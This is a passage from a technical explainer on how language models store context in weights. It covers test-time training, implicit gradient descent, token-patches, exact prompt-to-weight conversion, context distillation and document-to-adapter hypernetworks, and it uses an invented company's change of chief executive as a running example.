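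Tandon and colleagues apply the same rule to text that the model writes. After every 1,000 tokens it writes, the model takes a gradient step on those tokens. If it has guessed that Mensah used to be Norvik's head of finance, training on that guess will tend to make the model more likely to repeat it.

### Better prediction without recall

Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 164 billion tokens and compared them on books, with contexts from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a slightly lower loss than full attention, by the same margin at every length. Models built on Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet fell further behind as the context grew. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed the text 2.7 times as fast as full attention. However, training on 8,000-token texts took 3.4 times as long as for full attention.

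Part of the lower loss doesn't come from storing the text, because TTT-E2E already predicted better than an ordinary transformer in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. The researchers suggest that TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the next batch of tokens, whereas an ordinary transformer's fixed weights have to suit every later point in the text. But the updates clearly store some information from the text too, because a model with the same attention window and no updates had the highest loss at 128,000 tokens.

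The result was very different on "needle in a haystack" tests, where the models had to find a pass-key, a number or a long random identifier hidden in a long, unrelated text. The scores below are shares of correct answers. Every model except the one with full attention throughout uses 8,000-token windows in at least some layers.

| Model | Pass-key, 8,000 tokens | Pass-key, 32,000 | Pass-key, 128,000 | Number, 128,000 | Identifier, 128,000 |
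|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Window attention only | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Five window layers per full layer | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| LaCT | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| TTT-E2E | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

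An 8,000-token window covers a quarter of a 32,000-token text and a sixteenth of a 128,000-token one. If the pass-key is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model that can find it only inside the window should score about 0.25 at the shorter length and 0.06 at the longer. TTT-E2E scored 0.24 and 0.06. Neither its updated weights nor the recurrent memories in the other models therefore seem to have helped find the pass-key.

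Tandon and colleagues attribute the gap to compression, which leaves out details that seem irrelevant. A needle, such as a random identifier, is deliberately unrelated to the text around it. It does little to help predict the rest of a book, so training for prediction does little to preserve it. The updates would be more likely to raise the probability of Mensah's name as Norvik's chief executive if a long report on the company mentioned him on every page. If he appeared in only one footnote, the model might well give Adler's name once the footnote had left the window.

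Ordinary pretraining has a similar effect. A model can answer that Adler leads Norvik without being able to recite any page that said so. In this respect, what TTT-E2E keeps from a text resembles parametric knowledge more than a cache. But the experiments show only that the updates improve prediction. They do not test whether the model can still use a fact from the text to answer questions and draw inferences once the fact has left the window, which a belief would require.

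### A second MLP that stays fixed

Updating weights to store new text may damage knowledge from pretraining. To guard against this, Tandon and colleagues added a second MLP to each updated block that stays fixed while the model reads. They describe this MLP as "safe" storage for the pretrained knowledge. They made the MLPs narrower throughout the network to keep the total number of parameters the same.

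Researchers who wanted models to learn in their own weights thus reintroduced a boundary between weights that can change during reading and those that stay fixed. The boundary separates two layers of the same type within a single block, so it depends entirely on which layer the program is allowed to rewrite.

However, facts learned in pretraining can be stored on either side of this boundary, because pretraining sets both the fixed MLP and the starting weights of the changeable one. The method does not confine Adler's name to the fixed MLP. The name could be spread over both MLPs, the attention matrices and the earlier blocks, and these last two also stay fixed. After the model reads the press release, the changeable MLP might push the prediction towards Mensah while the fixed one still pushes it towards Adler. Both contribute to the same running vector, and later layers receive only the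 combined result.

The second MLP, which stays fixed, still has a purpose when the other weights are reset after each document. A reset stops updates from carrying over to the next document, but a model partway through a long document may need its old knowledge to understand the rest. Saka's results on mathematics problems suggest that updates can damage that knowledge, at least in weights that were not trained to be updated. The main TTT-E2E experiments do not measure how much knowledge the fixed MLP preserves.

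### Using a pretrained matrix as the memory

TTT-E2E needs its own resource-intensive training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an existing model and adds no separate memory. It describes MLPs as slow weights that hold general knowledge from pretraining, but uses the final matrix of some of them as fast weights. In the adapted models, these were the MLPs in every sixth layer. The attention layers remain in place.

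The earlier matrices of an MLP turn a token's vector into an intermediate vector $z$, and the final matrix $W$ turns $z$ into the output. After each chunk of text, In-Place TTT changes $W$ by

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_{t} \hat v_t z_t^\top$$

where the sum runs over the tokens in the chunk. This is the additive write of linear attention, with $z_t$ as the key and $\hat v_t$ as the value, but $W$ starts from its pretrained numbers instead of zero. A small trained module computes $\hat v_t$ from the tokens around position $t$, including the ones that come next within the chunk.

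Feng and colleagues chose this target because a memory that reproduces the current token is of little use for predicting the following one. Suppose the press release contains the words "Paul Mensah", and "Paul" comes up again in a later chunk. A memory that stored the vector for "Paul" under the key for "Paul" would return "Paul" again. If it stored the vector for "Mensah" under that key, the second "Paul" would retrieve it and raise the score of "Mensah" as the next word. They prove that, on average, this score rises by at least

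$$\eta \times c^2 \times m$$

where $c^2$ is the smallest squared length of a token's vector and $m$ is the average match between the two keys. The proof assumes that different tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors and that everything else the model has read contributes nothing on average. The last assumption is a strong one for a long document, most of which may have nothing to do with Norvik.

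To test In-Place TTT, researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same additional tokens, about 35 billion, one with the method and one without. The copy with In-Place TTT scored 78.7 per cent on RULER at 64,000 tokens, compared with 74.3 for the other copy, and 77.0 compared with 74.8 at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens it scored slightly lower, 96.1 compared with 96.6. Since both copies could attend to the whole text, these results do not show how much the matrices can recall on their own.

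A comparison of models trained from scratch with window attention gives better evidence. At 8,000 tokens, the RULER score was 9.9 per cent without updates and 26.8 per cent with them, while a model with full attention and no updates scored 38.1 per cent. So training can make rewritten MLP weights useful for recall, even though Saka's untrained updates recovered nothing. The reason TTT-E2E did so poorly on needle-retrieval tests is less clear, because the two methods differ in their loss, training data and tests.

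In-Place TTT puts information from pretraining and from the text in the same matrix, but an engineer can still separate the two. If $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix and $\Delta W$ is the sum of the writes so far, the output is

$$Wz = W_0 z + \Delta W z$$

The first term comes from the pretrained matrix and the second from the updates made while reading. Anyone with a copy of the original weights can compute both terms and check, for example, whether the second favours Mensah. The split is exact only at that matrix, because $z$ already depends on the context through attention and on any updated layers below. The rest of the model receives only the sum. In TTT-E2E, the updates change every matrix in an MLP, including those before its non-linear step, so the output doesn't split into these two terms.

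At the end of each document, the program restores $W_0$ so that updates from one text do not affect the next. The designers thus put back another boundary, but it separates two uses of the same matrix. While the model is reading, no separate storage protects what pretraining stored in that matrix. Feng and colleagues do cap the size of each update in their tests of Qwen3-4B, mainly to keep the calculation stable on long texts.

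### Writing more strongly what matters to the question

Artificial tests such as RULER may overstate how well the method works. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about long chat histories of around 115,000 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.4 per cent without updates and 33.6 per cent with them. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent.

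They suspected that irrelevant passages were interfering with relevant ones, since In-Place TTT writes every chunk with the same strength. The benchmark records which parts of a history contain the answer, so they could test this directly on the Llama model. Increasing the write strength for chunks containing the answer raised accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent, while increasing it for the other chunks lowered accuracy from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent. The theorem's assumptions rule out this interference.

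In ordinary use nobody knows where the answer is, so Select-TTT estimates its location. It scores each chunk by how much probability the model's internal vectors give to the words of the user's question. It then writes high-scoring chunks into the weights more strongly and the rest more weakly, keeping the average strength about the same. With this rule the Llama model scored 37.4 per cent and Qwen3-4B scored 28.8 per cent.

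One group of questions is about facts that change during the history, as when Mensah replaces Adler. Of 78 such questions, the Llama model answered 39 correctly without updates, 37 with In-Place TTT and 41 with Select-TTT. These differences are too small to show that either method makes a model better or worse at revising beliefs.

Select-TTT needs the question before it updates its weights, so what it stores depends on the question as well as the text. Two users could give the model the same chat history and end up with different weights because one asked about Norvik's chief executive and the other about its headquarters. Similarly, a recurrent model handles a long text better when the question comes first.

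### Fine-tuning on a puzzle's examples

Weight updates during use can also teach a model how to do a task. Tandon and colleagues describe a system by Akyürek and colleagues for few-example reasoning problems such as ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few solved examples of a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. The system makes altered copies of the solved examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then has it solve the new grid.

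A puzzle gives the model different training data from a document. When the model reads a document, its only training target is the next token, and it usually goes through the text once. A puzzle comes with correct answers, and the altered copies turn a handful of examples into a small training set that follows a single rule. The model succeeds if it can apply that rule to a grid it has not seen, so the updated weights may hold something closer to a temporary skill than to a belief about the world.

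A few plain gradient steps on worked examples do not always improve a model's accuracy. Saka trained two models on four worked examples of a legal task, for either one pass or ten, and their accuracy hardly changed. The task may have been a poor test, though, because a third model did no better when given worked examples in its prompt.

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, took the approach further. According to Tandon and colleagues, for each hard problem it generated easier related ones and trained on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It performed at silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such systems return to their original weights after each problem, because the problems are independent and the rule behind one puzzle would usually be wrong for the next.

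## How a prompt can be rewritten as a change of weights

An ordinary transformer does not change its weights while it reads. But several groups of researchers have found ways to write the effect of a prompt as a change of weights, and some describe this as the model fine-tuning itself on its context. If that description were right, any model that read the press release would in effect have Paul Mensah's name in its weights, and in-context belief would be a kind of parametric belief. Whether it is right depends largely on whether one change of weights works for everything the model reads next or each token needs a new one.

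### In-context learning as implicit gradient descent

Suppose a prompt gives two solved examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and then asks about 3. A good language model answers 6, though nobody has trained it on this prompt. In 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed that models do this by running a form of gradient descent on the examples within a forward pass.

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights for which this is literally true. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, set out the construction. It uses attention without the softmax. The key and query hold an example's input, and the value holds the error that a starting model $W_0$ makes on that example. With $N$ examples, inputs $x_i$ and answers $y_i$, the layer's output for a new input $x$ is, apart from its sign,

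$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_0 x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

This equals $\Delta W x$, by the same regrouping that turns linear attention into a matrix, where $\Delta W$ is one gradient step on the squared error. With $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$, a gradient step on the two examples moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3. The attention formula gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 3. The right answer is 6, and further steps would get closer to it. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which summarises this research, a stack of such layers can carry out one step per layer.

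The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that training finds such weights when the training data are random linear regression problems. Language models train on ordinary text, so the result may not apply to them.

Dai and colleagues made the bolder claim that language models pretrained on ordinary text also learn from examples in the prompt by implicitly fine-tuning themselves. They measured how these examples changed the output of each attention layer, and found that fine-tuning on them changed it in a similar direction. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found that this measure was flawed because it rescaled the outputs before subtracting the original one, which left part of the original in both differences.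 Two unrelated random changes could therefore score 0.25, where 1 means the same direction.

On a corrected measure, the trained model averaged about 0.09 over five datasets, and so did a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples. On a measure based on attention scores, the trained model did somewhat better, at 0.22 compared with 0.15. Deutch and colleagues point out that a layer's response to a prompt depends only on earlier layers, while its gradient depends on later ones too. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that trains each layer on its own prediction, the similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17 over six datasets, which is still low.

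Shen and colleagues also point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald's construction would need more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. They add that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, while a language model's answers depend heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt. Some versions of gradient descent do depend on order, but LLaMA-7B was more sensitive to it than the two versions they tested. These objections count against Dai's claim about real language models, but von Oswald's construction still proves what a transformer can do.

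Shen and colleagues count a weight change as equivalent to a set of examples in the prompt only if the changed model without the examples gives the same output as the original model with them, for every test input. Later theorems drop that requirement, which is why they are exact for real transformers.

### A patch for one token

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the model's output and work out which change of weights would produce it without the context. In a transformer block, the context can reach the feed-forward layer, or MLP, only through attention. Let $z$ be the vector that enters the MLP at some token when the model reads that token alone, and $z_C$ the vector that enters when the model has also read the context. The first thing the MLP does is multiply by a matrix $W$. Everything after that step depends on the result of the multiplication,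 so it is enough to find a change $\Delta W$ for which

$$(W + \Delta W)\,z = W z_C$$

One solution is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^\top}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this by $z$ produces $z^\top z$, which equals $\lVert z \rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, leaving $W(z_C - z)$. Adding $Wz$ gives $W z_C$. The change is an outer product, so it has rank one, and Dherin and colleagues prove that no other solution has a smaller sum of squared entries. They call this change a token-patch. The block also adds attention's output directly to the token's running vector, bypassing the MLP, so a full patch must change the MLP's last bias too.

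Take $W$ to be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and suppose the context moves the MLP's input from $z = (1, 0)$ to $z_C = (1, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W + \Delta W)\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

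The patched matrix gives the right result with no context. Now suppose that at another token the same context moves the input from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. The patched matrix turns $(0, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, as if the model had never read the context, because the patch has no effect on any vector perpendicular to the $z$ it came from.

A different matrix would work for both tokens. Adding $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ to the identity sends both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. But if a third token has the input $(1, 1)$ and the context leaves it unchanged, the sum sends it to $(2, 2)$ instead. In $d$ dimensions, one matrix can match arbitrary targets for $d$ linearly independent vectors, and later text can produce far more than $d$ vectors. Dherin and colleagues accept that, in general, no single fixed change can represent a context exactly.

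*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every position in a text and every block, with a separate patch for each position in each block. If a model reads the press release and then the question of who leads Norvik, the last token of the question and the first token of the answer have different sets of patches.

The patch has the same form as a delta-rule write, with $z$ as the key and $W z_C$ as the value. But a delta-rule model actually changes the matrix, and later tokens pass through the changed version. Dherin and colleagues call the transformer's update implicit because the transformer never computes the patch.

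### Patching a whole model

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) adapt the theorem to current designs. Google's open Gemma models have no bias at the end of the MLP to absorb the part of attention's output that bypasses the MLP. Their MLPs also begin with two matrices instead of one, and end by multiplying each number in the result by its own trained scale. The researchers give each of the two matrices a rank-one patch and change the scales to make up the remaining difference. They prove that this reproduces the block's output exactly if none of the numbers to be scaled is zero.

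For a whole model, they patch one block at a time:

1. Run the original model on the full context and record the output of every block at the current token.
2. Start again with the current token alone. Patch the first block so that its output matches the record, pass that output to the second block, patch that one, and continue to the top.
3. Read off the next token, add it to the context, and compute new patches from step 1.

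In one test, Gemma 3 1B was asked to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the original at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, the tokens matched 87.5 per cent of the time, because computing the new scales can involve dividing by numbers close to zero. A version of the method that makes most of the change in a matrix brought the match back to 100 per cent. The method also worked on Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context, and on Falcon 7B, which has a different design.

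These tests confirm that the algebra holds despite rounding errors. A different result was very unlikely, because the procedure computes each patch from the output that the patch has to reproduce. The procedure also saves no work, because every new token requires another pass over the full context.

Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many patches would give the same output, and they prefer small ones spread over all the layers. In theory, a patch to the last block alone could reproduce the effect of the whole prompt, but in practice this ran into rounding problems. The position of a patch therefore doesn't show where the model keeps what it has read about Mensah.

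### Whether a patch is evidence of a belief

The formula for the patch works for any $z_C$ and any nonzero $z$, whatever makes them differ. A patch would exist if someone pasted in a shopping list instead of the press release, or if a hardware fault added random noise to the MLP's input. Dherin and colleagues say their result holds even for the random weights a network has before training. The existence of a patch therefore cannot show that a model has learned anything from a text, let alone that it has stored a belief.

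The patch also doesn't explain the answer, because computing the patch requires $z_C$, and by the time $z_C$ exists, attention has already brought in whatever the block will use from the press release. And a patch for one token doesn't guide answers to many different questions, as a belief does.

A change of weights can sometimes be rewritten as a change of input, too. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta$ to a square, invertible matrix $W$, then for every input $z$, applying the original $W$ to $z + W^{-1}\Delta z$ gives the same output as applying $W + \Delta$ to $z$. Anyone who takes the first rewriting as proof that in-context beliefs are really parametric would therefore also have to accept that some parametric beliefs are really in-context.

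Defenders of the theorem can accept much of this. Dherin and colleagues present the patch as a way to analyse what a model does, and Goldwaser and colleagues state that being able to compress a context into weights does not imply that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm. A patch can still measure influence. It is zero at tokens where the press release makes no difference, and large relative to $W$ and $z$ where the press release makes a large difference. But the difference $z_C - z$ already contains this information without any mention of weights.

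Dherin and colleagues also show that when context is added one token at a time, the successive patches are steps of gradient descent. They concede that this follows from the algebra, because any sequence of additive changes is gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss.

A better reply comes from an experiment whose result the formula does not guarantee. Dherin and colleagues took a transformer trained on linear regression and computed its patches as it read more examples. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced prediction error in much the same way, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that, on such problems, the implicit changes resemble learning. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the transformer was trained on regression problems rather than text.

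If one fixed change of weights could replace the press release for every later question, the objection would be much weaker, because the change would be a lasting state of the model and the model would not need to recompute it from the text.

### When a prompt converts exactly

For linear attention, such a change exists, because a prompt simply adds a fixed matrix $S_C$ to the memory $S$. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, add a new parameter $B$ to the memory, so that a query gives

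$$o = (S + B)\,q$$

If we set $B = S_C$ and delete the prompt, every later output stays the same, whatever text follows. In the earlier linear attention example, two tokens produced the memory $(2.2, 1.6)$. With $B = (2.2, 1.6)$ and neither token in the context, every query would get the same result as before. Models that divide by a running sum of keys need a second added term. The method works in models with many layers because later tokens can't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so one pass over the prompt is enough to compute $B$ for every layer.

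Chen and colleagues also show why changing the existing weights is not enough. The trained matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ act only on tokens that are present. If no text follows the prompt, a model without the prompt builds a memory of zero, whatever the values of those matrices, but the required memory is $S_C$, which is generally not zero.

Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this, since it exactly incorporates the context into existing MLP weights. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues want one weight change that works for all later text, whereas Dherin and colleagues allow a new change for each token.

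Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on a 12-layer linear-attention model that had to continue letter patterns set by a prompt. Accuracy was 99.95 per cent with the prompt, 2.23 per cent without it, and 99.95 per cent again once $B$ had replaced it. For ordinary softmax attention, they could only approximate the conversion. In GPT-2, removing the prompt changed the raw scores for the next token by 16.56 per cent on average, and the added term reduced the gap to 9.17 per cent. One prompt was a sentence about Bill Gates's birthplace. Given only "He is the CEO of", the converted model continued with Microsoft, while the original continued with a cryptocurrency exchange.

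Chen and colleagues point out that adding $B$ is the same as starting the recurrent state at $S_C$ instead of zero. The conversion therefore saves the model's state after it reads the prompt and loads that state at the start of each later conversation. The conversion is exact because linear attention had already turned the prompt into a matrix. If Norvik did this with its press release, Mensah's name would be stored in a fixed parameter that no gradient step had changed. Norvik could restore the original model at any time by removing $B$.

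### Reusable patches

For a standard transformer, one fixed patch can only approximate a prompt, and how well it does so has to come from experiments. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction, and record the MLP's input each time. They then look for a single matrix that comes as close as possible to all the separate token-patches:

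$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i W \delta_i\, z_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \delta_i = z_{C,i} - z_i$$

This is the least-squares fit that MesaNet uses for its memory, with the inputs $z_i$ as keys and the changes $W\delta_i$ as values. For the tokens $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in the earlier example, it gives the matrix that worked for both. The method also needs the average of the differences, which replaces the bias change. Context distillation has the same aim but uses gradient descent.

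They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, using only five or ten examples for most tasks.

| Task | With the prompt | With the patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming the capital of a country | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 entries in an invented dictionary | 100% | 91% |

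A patch can carry an instruction such as "Multiply the numbers". Another patch, for rewriting abusive sentences politely, reduced the share of toxic outputs from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as the prompt did. The result for capitals is harder to explain, because the slow weights already contain the capitals and the prompt only tells the model to name them. Five countries may have been too few to produce a patch that works for other countries.

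The dictionary test is the most relevant to belief, because the model could not have learned the entries in pretraining. But the score of 91 per cent comes from questions with the same wording as those that produced the patch. When Mazzawi and colleagues reworded the questions, accuracy fell:

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
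| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

They attribute the drop to overfitting. They don't report how the full prompt scored on the reworded questions, so some of the drop may come from harder wording. Still, rewording caused a similar drop when Saka trained a model repeatedly on a single sentence. A model with a patch made from the press release might answer "Who leads Norvik?" correctly but miss "Who will sign Norvik's next letter to shareholders?", while a model that believed Mensah had taken over should answer both correctly.

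### The same algebra in ROME

ROME, the editing method that Sen Sharma and colleagues applied to Mamba, also changes a trained matrix by one outer product. Any rank-one change that makes $W$ return a new value $v$ for a key $k$ must have the form

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,u^\top}{u \cdot k}$$

for some vector $u$ that is not perpendicular to $k$. The token-patch has $k = z$, $v = W z_C$ and $u = z$. In ROME, $k$ is the vector that represents a subject such as Norvik, and $v$ is an output that leads the model to say "Mensah". The vector $u$ determines how much the edit affects other inputs, so a good choice leaves the answers about other companies alone.

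Dherin and colleagues suggest that factual edits work because they act on the same mechanism a model uses to adapt to its context. The shared outer-product form is weak support for this, because an outer product is the simplest change that gives one vector a new output. Two methods could both use one without sharing a mechanism.

The more important difference is whether the change persists. In the identity-matrix example, leaving the first patch in the model would turn a later input of $(2, 5)$ into $(2, 7)$, because the patch adds $(0, 1)$ for every unit an input has in the direction $(1, 0)$. A lasting rank-one change thus affects any later input that resembles its key. ROME uses this by choosing a key that should recur whenever a text mentions the subject. The model never stores the token-patch for the press release, so that patch has no such lasting effect.

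## Moving context into lasting weights

Norvik might want an assistant that answers "Mensah" in every conversation without the press release in its prompt. Engineers can turn a text into lasting changes to a model's weights in several ways, most of which use the same training method.

### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a text as it would have answered with it. One copy of the model, the teacher, has fixed weights $\theta$ and reads both the context $c$ and a question $x$. A second copy, the student, has weights $\theta_c$ and reads only the question. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

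$$L = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\ln \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, c)}{p_{\theta_c}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the teacher has the press release in its context and gives Mensah a probability of 90 per cent and Adler 10, while the student starts with the reverse. The loss is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "Mensah" would keep pushing the student's probability for Mensah towards 100 per cent. If the press release makes no difference to the teacher's answer, the distillation loss is zero from the start and training leaves the student unchanged.

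The method needs questions as well as the text, because training on one question may not help with others. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) had models write the questions. They used four collections of about 200 documents each, with 1,000 test questions per collection, and generated 30 training questions for every test question. Training Llama-3-8B took 24 hours on one GPU. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

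| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with retrieved documents | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
| Distilled model, no documents | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 |
| Model fine-tuned on answers to the same questions, no documents | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 |

Distillation scored less than three points below retrieval, and slightly above it on Reddit. But the retrieval system will sometimes have missed the right documents, so the gap between distillation and having the right text in the context is probably larger. Training on the documents themselves with next-token prediction gave only 31 to 63 per cent.

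Distillation also lowered the model's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent. Kujanpää and colleagues brought it back to 37.2 per cent by mixing in unrelated instructions and training the student to answer them as it had before distillation.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested a case closer to the Norvik one, using 5,000 invented news-style passages that report changes in the world. Their method, DiSC, needs no generated questions. It picks a sentence in a passage, has the teacher predict it after reading everything before it, and trains the student to make the same predictions without the earlier sentences. On multiple-choice questions that pitted the new facts against outdated ones, DiSC raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from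 15.5 to 44.2 per cent, so more than half its answers were still wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 40.9 per cent, but it cut the model's score on hard mathematics problems from 49.9 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 44.3 after DiSC. Padmanabhan and colleagues give no score for the same questions with the passages in context, so their result does not show how much accuracy was lost by moving the facts into weights.

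*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer variant in which the student generates its own answers during training, without the context. Training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes by reducing the reverse divergence, which is large when the student assigns high probability to text that the teacher assigns low probability.

However, *When Context Returns* (2026) found that after on-policy distillation, restoring the context can make the student fail questions it answers correctly without it. Training doesn't prevent this, because the loss only compares the student without the context to a teacher with it. The paper proposes adding a loss term that keeps the student's answers with the context close to its answers without it. The contexts studied are things like system prompts and worked reasoning rather than news. Still, if a model had simply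 come to believe that Mensah leads Norvik, showing it the press release again should not make it less likely to say so.

### Adapters from a single reading

Distilling every new document separately is slow. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, can learn to do the same job in one pass. The output is usually a LoRA adapter, a small addition to a trained matrix $W$:

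$$W' = W + BA = W + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^\top$$

The rows $a_i$ of $A$ and the columns $b_i$ of $B$ form $r$ outer products, so in fast-weight terms an adapter stores $r$ values $b_i$ under $r$ keys $a_i$.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 309-million-parameter hypernetwork with the context distillation loss, averaged over many documents. The frozen language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork turns each layer's vectors into eight outer products for the last matrix of the next MLP. Documents longer than 8,000 tokens get eight more for each additional chunk, so the adapter still grows with the text, but far more slowly than a cache.

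With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the adapters preserved 82.5 per cent of the score that the model got with the text in its context on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. On 100 of these examples, Charakorn and colleagues compared the hypernetwork with ordinary distillation:

| Method | Share of the in-context score | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 98.8% | 9 seconds |
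| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
| Distillation on 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 seconds |

The first row shows that a small adapter can store the answer when it is trained on the question the user will ask. Much of the loss in the other rows therefore comes from training without knowing that question in advance.

Doc-to-LoRA also recovered, with near-perfect accuracy, a four-digit number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens. TTT-E2E's weight updates did not help on this kind of test. But Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork was trained on examples of this kind, whereas TTT-E2E was trained only to predict text.

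Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, built a larger generator called CLIK, which produces all parts of the adapter together so that the layers fit one another. They compared it with three earlier generators, SHINE, Doc-to-LoRA and Generative Adapter (which trains on next-token prediction), using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for all four. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that it contains. Averaged over six sets of questions, the model scored 50.4 with the text in its context, 30.0 with a CLIK adapter, 21.2 with SHINE, 13.6 with Doc-to-LoRA and about 12 with Generative Adapter. With neither text nor adapter, it scored about 17.

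F1 is lower for wordy answers, which makes the older methods look worse than they are. On SQuAD, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 79 per cent of the right words, compared with 90 per cent when the model had the text, but only 20 per cent of the words in its answers were right. Zhong and colleagues also ran tests that depend less on style. Some used invented facts, and others used passages that contradict a well-known fact. In another, two copies of a passage differed in one fact, and a method passed only if it answered correctly for both. The scores are percentages.

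| Method | Invented facts | Both copies right | Follows the contradicting passage | Keeps the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | 91.4 | 88.6 | 84.7 | 11.9 |
| CLIK | 67.4 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 32.4 |
| SHINE | 54.6 | 34.9 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 44.9 | 22.8 | 37.9 | 55.4 |
| No text, no adapter | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The last two columns show Norvik's problem. An adapter made from the press release adds its output to that of the trained matrices, which still favour Adler. With CLIK, the model answered with the old fact about a third of the time, nearly three times as often as when the passage was in its context.

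Training CLIK's adapter generator took 39,100 GPU-hours. Once trained, it makes an adapter from 2,048 tokens in 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds to read the same text into a cache. Answering further questions takes about the same time with either method. Each adapter uses as much memory as a 288-token cache, so a short press release would take less memory as a cache.

CLIK's adapters differ mostly in the columns $b_i$ for the last matrix of each MLP. A version that generates only these columns and shares everything else between documents still scored 26.4. So, to a large extent, documents can share the same keys and differ only in the values stored under them.

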